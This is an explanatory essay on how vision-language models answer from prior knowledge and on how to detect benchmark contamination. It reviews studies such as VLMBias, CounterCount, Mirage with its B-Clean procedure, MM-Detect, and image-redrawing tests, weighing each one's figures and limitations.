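Suppose someone photographs a new pair of Adidas shoes and asks a vision-language model how many stripes the logo has. The photograph is not in any training set, but the model can answer "three" as soon as it recognises the brand, because it has learned that fact from thousands of other pictures and pages. This is prior knowledge rather than memorisation, because leaving any single picture of an Adidas shoe out of training would not change the answer.

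Prior knowledge helps a model with some passport fields but not others. A document number has no usual value, so a model has to read it or have memorized it from that passport. But if Norland's passports are always valid for ten years, a model that knows the rule can work out any holder's expiry date from the date of issue. Even if the evaluator invented a new holder and found no copies in the training data, the model could still answer without reading the expiry date. To test whether it reads the date, she needs a specimen on which the usual answer is wrong, such as a passport valid for seven years.

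### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made altered images of this sort for seven kinds of subject. They used image generators to alter realistic pictures of animals and logos, discarded unclear results by hand, and drew the other pictures with programs. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions about the images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

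The team first tested five models on 66 unmodified pictures to check that they knew the subjects, and all five scored 100%. On the VLMBias benchmark itself, the models' mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact about the subject.

| Subject | Change | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of circles, stripes or similar elements changed | 6% | 93% |
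| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Correct answer reversed | 24% | 76% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The table's row for illusions covers only the reversed pictures. The published mean also includes the original illusions, on which the familiar answer is correct. Without them, the mean would be about 13%.

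The altered pictures were not too hard for people. After seeing an altered animal for two seconds, participants gave the right number of legs in 93.75% of cases. After only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time, and about a third of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background by cutting the relevant object out of the realistic pictures and redrawing the others without their usual surroundings. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, only about half as much as the share of familiar answers fell (40.58 points, to 35.12%). Other mistakes rose from about 7% of answers to 27%, so the models also had trouble counting, which the familiar answers had partly hidden.

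### Original and reversed illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Vo and colleagues asked models whether the two circles were equal, both in the original figure and in an altered version where their sizes really differed. A model that compares the circles accurately gets both right. A model that only recognises the figure and recalls that its circles are equal answers "yes" both times, so it scores 100% on the originals, 0% on the altered versions and 50% overall.

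Guessing would also give 50% overall, so scores on the original and reversed illusions have to be reported separately. Across six illusions, GPT-4.1 scored 92% on the originals and 5% on the reversed versions. The five models averaged 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the reversed versions. Sonnet 3.7 was the exception, with 43% on the originals and 66% on the reversed versions.

A model might also miss a real difference because the difference is too small to notice. To test for this, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes control pictures that show the same shapes without the elements that create the illusion. GPT-5's score fell from 91.72% on the original illusions to 4.45% on the reversed versions, and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls.

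GPT-5 made many errors even without a famous figure to recognise, but the illusion roughly doubled the drop. For the Qwen models, the drop was smaller with the illusion than without it, which suggests that they mainly had trouble seeing the differences. Sun and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains the behaviour of all models.

Results from newer models are mixed. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked about the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. It also detected real differences of 10% almost without error.

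However, those real differences appeared only in control pictures without the misleading elements. The study therefore does not test familiar illusions altered to include a real difference, which would make the textbook answer wrong. For most of the illusions that compare two things, "the same" is both the correct and the textbook answer.

Other control pictures show that the models still rely partly on recognition. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs that seem to outline a triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outward so people no longer see a triangle, but both models still reported one at least 90% of the time. Three other figures produced the same kind of error. The drawings were new, so the models probably recognised the general shape of each figure and gave the answer that goes with it.

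### Counting the parts of 554 altered subjects

VLMBias has few kinds of subject, and some of its questions involve large numbers. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026) concentrates on small counts and covers 379 subjects, from rabbits to cars. An image generator made an ordinary picture of each subject, then changed the number of one part, producing a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People checked every image, and the final set has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures.

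The main test offered four possible counts for each picture. Across 16 models, mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, so individuals would probably do somewhat worse. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had reason to expect unusual counts.

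Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B was the best open model on the altered pictures, with 64.6%. A ranking based on ordinary pictures would therefore put Sonnet 5 ahead of a model that counts unusual parts much more accurately.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. If the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would have made up 33%. Models also missed removals more often than additions, giving the usual count in about two-thirds of cases when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

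A simple calculation shows how such models can score so well on ordinary pictures. Let *s* be the share of pictures for which a model counts correctly, and *u* the share for which it gives the usual number without counting. Then

accuracy on altered pictures = *s*

accuracy on ordinary pictures = *s* + *u*

because both routes lead to the right answer on an ordinary picture. With *s* = 49.5% and *u* = 39.1%, the expected accuracy on ordinary pictures is 88.6%, close to the 91.6% that Alzahrani and colleagues measured. The results therefore fit models that count no more carefully on ordinary pictures than on altered ones.

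### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. In a separate experiment, they warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. The blurring and the warning each raised mean accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 percentage points, to about 54%. Blurring did not fully hide the subject, since a feathered leg still suggests a bird.

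The team turned reasoning off in the main runs and limited answers to 128 tokens. They tried reasoning only on four open models, two each from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and it raised their mean accuracy by 3.8 points. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models in the study, were therefore tested only without reasoning, and the experiment does not show how much it would have helped them.

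VLMBias included commercial reasoning models, but o3 scored only 18.5% and o4-mini only 20.3%. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, reached 30.7%. Most of its lead came from the chess boards, where it scored 85%. It still counted the legs correctly for only 5% of the altered animals.

Tools such as zooming and cropping are another possible remedy. When o4-mini had access to them, it used them for about 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right. Its overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, to 25.1%. The 52% may partly reflect which questions it used the tools on.

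Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, supplied enlarged or cropped views instead of relying on the model to look more closely. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models and hurt some. Without the extra views, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts included the usual fact before the question, which makes this a harsher test than VLMBias or CounterCount.

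None of these counting results comes from the strongest current models. Watanabe's experiment is the most recent, but it concerns illusions and does not show whether Sonnet 5.5 would notice a dog's fifth leg.

### Whether prior knowledge causes the errors

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models that count poorly would give a spread of wrong counts, so the concentration on the usual count points to prior knowledge. But "four" is also the best guess for a model that cannot make out a horse's legs. The usual count would then dominate the errors even if prior knowledge had never overridden visual information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether the model had the right information when it gave the wrong answer.

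Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested three small models that almost never counted the legs of the altered VLMBias animals correctly. They redrew the animals from the numbers that represent the image in each model's final layer. The program that redrew them had trained only on ordinary images, so it was unlikely to add a fifth leg that those numbers didn't encode. Human judges found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures.

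This is good evidence that the information about the leg reached the model. But the model may still have been unable to count the legs, since the redrawn picture, like the original, shows five legs without stating how many there are.

To look for the leg count more directly, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the numbers from the image encoder of a small LLaVA model. It was right 95% of the time, and a classifier that used the language model's last layer was right 89% of the time. The complete LLaVA model was right only half the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

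The classifiers may have had an easier task than counting, because the five-legged animals came from edited pictures and editing can leave traces. The team also ran the experiment with drawings of four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The encoder's classifier was right 99% of the time on these drawings, but the complete model was right only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model thus failed to use much of the available information even when there was no usual number to rely on, though it did worse with the animals.

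Results from Moondream-2B are better evidence that the legs can be counted from the images. This small model has a counting function that marks the position of every object it counts. It counted the legs correctly for 74% of the altered animals, compared with 10% for the best of the five larger models. Because Moondream has to locate each leg, it cannot simply answer "four" when it recognises a horse.

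Alzahrani and colleagues found that two models gave more weight to the altered parts when they answered correctly than when they did not. Artificially increasing this weight raised mean accuracy across the 14 open models by only 3.3 points, even though the team chose the best of twelve settings for each model. Vo and colleagues describe a model that gave strong weight to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four". Too little weight on the relevant part of the image therefore explains only some of the errors.

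**Hiding the subject's name** in the question, for example by replacing "this parrot" with "this animal", barely changed accuracy or the share of usual answers in CounterCount. This shows that the word in the question is not what prompts the usual answer. Prior knowledge could still be the cause, because the model can see that the animal is a parrot. In VLMBias, adding the name to a neutral question lowered the mean accuracy of two models by 4.75 points, and the drop was by far the largest on the chess boards.

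The results on the patterned grids are harder to explain by prior knowledge alone. Vo and colleagues designed the grids from scratch, so no model could have learned them from the web. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, whose number rises from the edge of the grid towards the centre, and one cell breaks the pattern. When the models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. This suggests that patterns within a picture also influence the models' answers.

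However, the models may have read the wrong cell. Most cells have neighbours at the same distance from the edge, and these contain the number that fits the pattern. A model that was off by one cell would therefore often appear to be following the pattern. Vo and colleagues left the grids out of their check on unmodified pictures, so they do not report how well the models read an ordinary cell. Moondream, which did so well on the animals, got none of the grid questions right.

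The experiments show clearly that prior knowledge influences which wrong answer a model gives, but less clearly how often it causes an error that the model would otherwise have avoided. The results after removing the backgrounds suggest that this happens often, but also that many errors would remain if the subjects were unfamiliar.

### Whether this is contamination

There are good reasons not to call general knowledge of a picture's subject contamination. A model can acquire it from training data that do not contain the test picture, its question or anything made from them. If a developer removed every near-duplicate of a benchmark's horse pictures, the model could still answer that horses have four legs. This knowledge also helps with pictures the model was not trained on, so the argument for an inflated score fails, because it assumes that the help does not extend to new pictures.

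Prior knowledge is also useful. If a fence hides two of a horse's legs and a model is asked how many legs the horse has, "four" is a better answer than "two". People rely on prior knowledge too, as the participants who saw an animal for a fifth of a second did. A model trained to ignore what it knows would be worse at many ordinary tasks.

Sometimes the user wants the usual fact. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes experiments with 469 recoloured pictures, such as a blue strawberry, in which models had to name either the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. Li and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a model is shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but still gives red as the usual colour.

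Answering "four" without counting can be called contamination because the test is supposed to measure counting. The model reaches its score by other means, which meets Angulo and colleagues' condition for contamination, and the score measures counting no better than if the model had memorised the answer sheet. Some of these questions can be answered without a picture.

It seems more useful to reserve the word "contamination" for test material in the training data, because leaked material and common knowledge need different remedies. Decontamination can remove a leaked picture, but not a fact that appears in millions of places. When a model can answer from common knowledge, the fault lies in the choice of test items, and the test's designer can correct it by including pictures for which the usual answer is wrong.

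Whether the fault matters depends on how the evaluator will use the score. The points a model gets by relying on the ten-year rule are valid if she wants to know how often it will give the right expiry date on ordinary passports, but misleading if she wants it to catch passports with the wrong expiry date.

A larger sample of ordinary documents would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model read passports with Sonnet 5's accuracy on CounterCount, and one passport in a thousand had an unusual date. Its overall accuracy would be 0.999 × 96.9% + 0.001 × 47.5%, or about 96.85%, which is almost the same as its 96.9% accuracy on ordinary passports.

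Test designers therefore have to include altered images deliberately (researchers also use these to detect contamination). Altered images work best when paired with ordinary ones, because a model that always answered as if the picture had been altered could do well on the altered half alone, much as Sonnet 3.7 did better on reversed illusions than on the originals. A stricter score counts a pair only if the model gets both pictures right. Based on the two published accuracies for Sonnet 5 on CounterCount, this score would be between 44.4% and 47.5%.

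## Answering questions about a picture that is not shown

In a no-image test, the evaluator asks the benchmark's questions as plain text, without the pictures, and counts how many the model still gets right. The makers of VQA, an early set of questions about photographs, already reported scores for models that received only the questions, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

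Suppose the evaluator asks, without a picture, for the document number on Norland's old specimen passport, and the model answers "X0001234". Nobody guesses such a number, so it was almost certainly in the training data. Most right answers are less telling. Apart from luck, they have three possible explanations:

- **Leaked answers.** The training data contained the test question with its answer, or another text that states the answer.
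- **General knowledge.** A model that knows Norland's ten-year rule can say how long the passport is valid.
- **Clues in the wording or the answer options.** "In which year did Norland issue this ten-year passport, which expires in 2031?" gives the answer away. So does a list of options in which the correct one always comes third.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the picture may be using an answer leaked into its training data, general knowledge, or clues in the question. Only leaked answers are contamination, since general knowledge and clues help just as much with a picture made after the model was trained. Clues alone can be enough for a perfect score. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on multiple-choice questions about volume that had a fixed layout.

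### Filtering out questions that need no image

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 22 text-only language models the questions from six image benchmarks. GeminiPro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a collection of college-level problems with figures, where guessing gives 22.1%. Some questions required only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"), and others contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"). In ScienceQA, which covers school science, 57.2% of the questions were each answered correctly by at least six of eight large models.

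Other questions did seem to need the picture, but the models answered them anyway. Chen and colleagues suspected leaks, and looked for more of them by comparing each vision-language model with the language model inside it. They defined two measures:

multi-modal gain = *S*_image − *S*_no image

multi-modal leakage = max(0, *S*_no image − *S*_text)

On MMMU, the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with pictures and 43.6% without them, while the language model it was built on scored 25.7%. Its gain, the difference between its own two scores, was therefore 1.2 points. Its leakage, the difference between its score without pictures and the language model's score, was 17.9 points. However, the language model scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points.

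To build a better benchmark, the team had eight language models try all 22,401 questions and kept the 11,607 that no more than two of them got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 questions that required the picture. On the result, called MMStar, the 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, where guessing gives 24.6%. Eight of them had done the filtering, so their low scores prove little, but none of the other 14 did noticeably better than chance either. (Scores far below chance come largely from models that refused to answer.)

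The filter also removed some good questions by accident. If eight models guess independently among four options, more than two of them will be right on about 32% of the questions.

### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

Song and colleagues used MMStar to look for leaks in language models' training text. They reasoned that if a question requires its picture and a text-only model answers it without guessing, the question was probably in the model's training data. They tested six language models used in vision-language models, and told each to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Accuracy, which they treated as the contamination rate, ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B, the language model they list for LLaVA-1.5.

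That reading holds only if the instruction removes just lucky guesses. Song and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-7B with 1,000 questions. Without the instruction, the model never abstained and scored 44.8%. With it, the model abstained 238 times and scored 25.6%. Guessing among four options on 238 questions should produce only about 60 right answers, but the model gave 192 fewer right answers with the instruction. It must have abstained on many questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly, or changed right answers to wrong ones on other questions.

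The remaining evidence of leaks is weak. LLaMA2-7B was right on 256 of the 762 questions it answered, or 34%, which is somewhat better than guessing. The other models may have scored lower only because they abstained more readily.

### Frontier models without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the no-image test on four leading models of 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). For each model and benchmark, they calculated

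mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Lucky guesses raise this ratio, however. The VQA-RAD test consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71%. The published figures are also not entirely consistent. Asadi and colleagues state that in every case the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy the images added. But by their counts elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) without images, and the images added another 37 points. The counts may come from a different run.

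Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist. The models rarely mentioned that an image was missing, and on average each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked about the same non-existent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Because models invent such details, a passport number that a model gives without a picture is a sign of a leak only if the number is correct.

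Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the way the models learn. Write *H* for the uncertainty about the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a training error that exceeds the overall minimum by only

*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the questions mostly give their answers away, this is close to zero, and training barely favours a model that looks. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing pictures, so nothing teaches the model to decline them.

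### Leaving the image out or asking for a guess

In the main experiment, Asadi and colleagues left out the images without telling the model. One prompt, for example, still told it to answer "based on the microscopy image". They then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions, but told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. In MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects when the model was told, higher in five and the same in two.

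They conclude that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that answers as if the image were there also uses patterns that people cannot easily spot. If so, benchmark designers who ask for a guess will underestimate how many of their questions need no image. A simpler possibility is that the wording changes how often a model gives an answer. The makers of Video-MME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the videos, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports 41.4% and attributes the difference to small changes in the prompt that turn refusals into answers. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately and try several prompts before deciding that a question requires its picture.

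In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of a picture that is not there. Rewriting the questions would help only when the model answers from the text. The researchers looked for both mechanisms inside open models, but they labelled an answer a mirage if the model responded in much the same way with and without the image. This can also happen when the model reads the image correctly and the text suggests the same answer.

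**Naming the dataset** in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the datasets' patterns from public training portions and leaked test items. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these two sources, and a name such as "MicroVQA" might also help by indicating the type of question. Naming a nonexistent dataset would be a useful control. The prompts in the main experiment named the dataset on all six benchmarks, so the 70% to 80% figure includes any gain from the names.

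### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the training portion of ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays. Although the model could not take in images, it outperformed every frontier vision-language model in the comparison on the private test portion and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

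The human scores come from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark. Three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 sampled cases. The result shows that a high score on this test requires no ability to read X-rays, but because the readers were residents, it is not a fair measure of experienced radiologists.

Leaked test items are an unlikely cause, because the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark and the fine-tuning used only the benchmark's training portion. Patterns in the questions are a better explanation. GPT-4o wrote all the questions and answer options from radiologists' written reports, without the X-rays, and one model writing nearly 700,000 questions may easily repeat patterns that another model can learn.

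General knowledge probably helped too. More than a third of the questions ask about findings that are absent, and for these a rare disease may be a good guess whatever the X-ray shows. Ahmed and colleagues put 500 ReXVQA questions to five general-purpose models, which averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. None was specially trained for that study, though some are newer than the benchmark and their training data may have included it.

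Brown and colleagues measure how much the patterns contribute by splitting a benchmark's questions into five parts, training a text-only model on four of them, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has served as the test. The gain over the same model's score before training shows how much it learned from the other questions. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of that benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2".

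On MMStar, the gain was only 5.4 points, and on MMMU there was none, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pre-training. Leaked answers would produce the same result, because the model would also have learned them before the experiment. The method can thus identify clues in the questions but cannot separate general knowledge from contamination.

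### The B-Clean procedure

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure that they call B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training portion, and delete the questions that it answers correctly.
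4. Test the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied the procedure to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step. The row for guessing shows how many questions the procedure would delete if all three models picked options at random, assuming five options per question for the first two benchmarks and four for the third.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
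|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions left | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Deleted | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| Deleted if the models only guessed | 49% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5%, 15.4% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 76.0%, 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5%, 22.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8%, 23.2% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

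Many of the deleted questions were sound ones that the models answered correctly by luck. A question that requires its picture has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of surviving three independent guesses among four options. The surviving MMMU-Pro questions make up 24.7% of the original test. If all of them require their pictures, about 24.7/0.42 = 59% of the original questions did. If the three models always made the same guess, the figure would be 33%.

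Ahmed and colleagues found the same problem with their five models. The deletion rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from pure guessing, because models sometimes decline to answer and tend to share the same wrong guesses. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where luck matters much less, and only 8% of questions in DocVQA, the benchmark of scanned documents. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and deleting it only if the model is right every time, which would happen by guessing once in 64 attempts.

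The cleaned test is also harder for the models than a random sample of image-dependent questions would be. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Suppose the wording of a question inclines a model towards one option, and the image is too difficult for the model to change its answer. The procedure deletes the question if that option is right but keeps it if the option is wrong, so the model answers wrongly again when it is shown the image.

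The questions that remain after cleaning depend on which models take part in it. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one of their five models, the share of flagged questions fell from 46.1% to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on which one they left out. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the new scores as absolute, or comparing them with those of a model that did not take part in the cleaning.

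The researchers stress that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. After the swap, the two models were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to rule out chance.

### Images that a model has memorised by sight

The no-image test can find leaked text, but it misses contamination that depends on the picture. A model may recall an answer only when it sees the image. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated the general problem using text in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). They hid the correct answer in two code words and placed one in each half of the input. A model given only one half could do no better than chance, but a model given both could score 100% without understanding the text.

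The document-reading models that Pinto and colleagues studied reproduced some memorized answers when given a page with the answer erased, but none when given a plain black or white image.

A large gap between scores with and without images does not prove that a benchmark is free of contamination. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which open models correctly answer 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the images and only 5% to 9% without them. This is good evidence that the wording of the questions does not reveal the answers. But the gap could be just as large if the models had memorised the pictures together with the answers.

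The question "What is the document number?" would survive B-Clean because nothing in it points to Norland or Maria Muster, and no model is likely to guess "X0001234" without the picture. Once the evaluator attaches the old specimen, a model that has memorised it can give the number even if it cannot read the print.

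## Detecting contamination when the training data are secret

If the developer keeps its training data private, the evaluator cannot search them for the sample passport. The no-image test cannot rule out contamination either, since a model may recall the document number only when it receives the picture. But she can change the test item and see whether the score falls, measure how confident the model is about the original, or ask it to identify the picture.

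All of these approaches compare the model with an uncontaminated one that the evaluator does not have, so she must assume how such a model would behave. If she assumes wrongly, she may conclude that a clean model is contaminated (a false positive) or that a contaminated one is clean (a false negative).

### Shuffled options and masked captions

MM-Detect, a pair of tests by Song and colleagues, changes the text but not the picture. The first test shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always moves to a new position. A model that has learned "the answer to this question is B" should then do worse, while a model that works out the answer from the picture should do as well as before.

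The second test is for photographs with captions:

1. Translation software turns the caption into Chinese and back into English, which mostly keeps the meaning but changes much of the wording.
2. The program hides one noun, adjective or verb, chosen at random, in each version.
3. The model receives the photograph with each version and fills the gap.

A model that can complete the original caption but not the translated one has probably trained on the original. A test with the original caption alone would be hard to interpret, because a model can often guess the missing word from the photograph.

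Let CR be the share of correct answers on the original items and PCR the share on the changed ones. Song and colleagues use two measures:

Δ = PCR − CR

Φ = (items answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it) / (all items)

A clearly negative Δ suggests that much of the benchmark has leaked. Φ is meant to reveal leaks of individual items even when Δ is close to zero.

To check the method, the team trained LLaVA-1.5 with 1,340 test items from ScienceQA added to its fine-tuning data at different points.

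| Leaked items in training | Original order | Shuffled order | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 61.5% | +0.1 |
| Early | 71.5% | 68.1% | −3.4 |
| Middle | 69.4% | 67.3% | −2.1 |
| Late | 70.2% | 66.9% | −3.3 |

The caption test gave similar results. Training on 1,000 leaked items from NoCaps, a set of captioned photographs, produced a Δ between −3.4 and −6.1, compared with −0.9 for the clean model. The drop was smaller when fewer items were leaked.

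The shuffling test misses about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from leaked items. In the table, these items raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points in the original order and 5.9 points in the shuffled order, and Δ captures only the difference. The models may have learned the wording of the right answers instead of their positions, or some science that helps in either order. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who shuffles the options during training would weaken the test further.

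InternVL2 is a likely example of a missed leak. Its fine-tuning data included ScienceQA, but its Δ was only −0.3 on the benchmark's training portion and +0.8 on the test portion.

False positives are also likely, because the team counts any Δ of −0.2 or below as at least minor leakage and −2.9 or below as severe. Reordering the options changed LLaVA-1.5's answers from right to wrong on 10.5% of the ScienceQA test items and from wrong to right on 11.8%. If such changes are random, Δ has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,340 items, so a result classed as minor leakage could easily be due to chance.

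Another weakness of Φ is that it also counts inconsistent guessing. A model that made a new random guess among four options each time would have a Φ of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The highest Φ on MMStar, 17.7%, belonged to fuyu-8b, which scored only 28.2% there.

Song and colleagues applied the tests to twelve models, none newer than 2024, and concluded that commercial models were more contaminated than open ones. On ScienceQA, this conclusion rests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, which had a Δ of −5.3 on the training portion and −2.4 on the test portion. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed within 0.6 points of zero. The largest drop on captions, −5.7 for Phi-3-vision, was on a dataset the team had included for contrast because it was new. Either that dataset had leaked quickly or the translated captions were harder to complete. Developers have since replaced all twelve models, so these results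 are now of historical interest.

### A clean result from a test that models cannot do

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) built *RealBench* from popular posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In one task, a model receives the pictures from a post in the wrong order and chooses the right order from four options. To check for contamination, the team changed the position of the correct option among the four. Scores changed little, and the team concluded that none of the models had trained on the dataset.

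However, most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the easier version, GPT-4o scored 23.4% before the shuffle and 25.8% after it. A model that guesses scores about the same in any order, so the shuffle adds almost no information beyond the low original score. Some changes were larger. MiniCPM-V-2.6 fell from 25.6% to 20.8%, which would count as severe leakage on Song and colleagues' scale, although a model that starts at chance level has few memorized answers to lose.

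The test also could not detect whether a model had trained on the original posts. Zhao and colleagues created the four options when they built the benchmark, so a model trained on the posts but not the benchmark could not have memorised the order of the options.

### Redrawing the picture so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues change the picture instead. They set three requirements for a detector. It must work without a clean model for comparison (practicality), detect contamination whatever training method the developer used (reliability), and give a stronger signal the more often the model trained on the items (consistency). Their procedure for a multiple-choice item has four steps:

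1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random as the new answer.
2. GPT-4o receives the question with the old and new answers, and writes a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer is right.
3. An image generator, Flux, redraws the picture from the caption. An add-on called ControlNet holds it to the outlines of the original, so the composition stays much the same.
4. People discard every picture that does not have one clear answer.

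In one example, the tester redraws a road sign so that it shows a limit of 45 instead of 35. A model that has memorised the item should still answer "35". The tester flags the model if it is less accurate on the redrawn pictures than on the originals. This assumes that the redrawn pictures are no harder for an uncontaminated model.

People discarded many pictures in the last step, partly because image generators rendered printed text poorly. They kept 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA items. For MMStar, the paper reports 478 of 1,500 items in one place and 495 in others. The published scores must be based on 495, because a score of 37.78% is 187 out of 495, and no whole number out of 478 gives that percentage.

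The team then contaminated two open models by training them on the benchmark. They trained some versions with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the other versions, they updated all the weights.

| Model | Training on MMStar | Original pictures | Redrawn pictures | Difference, in points |
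|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LoRA, one pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LoRA, three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | All weights, three passes | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA, one pass | 77.4% | 73.3% | −4.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA, three passes | 91.5% | 67.5% | −24.0 |
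| Qwen2-VL | All weights, three passes | 96.8% | 44.0% | −52.7 |

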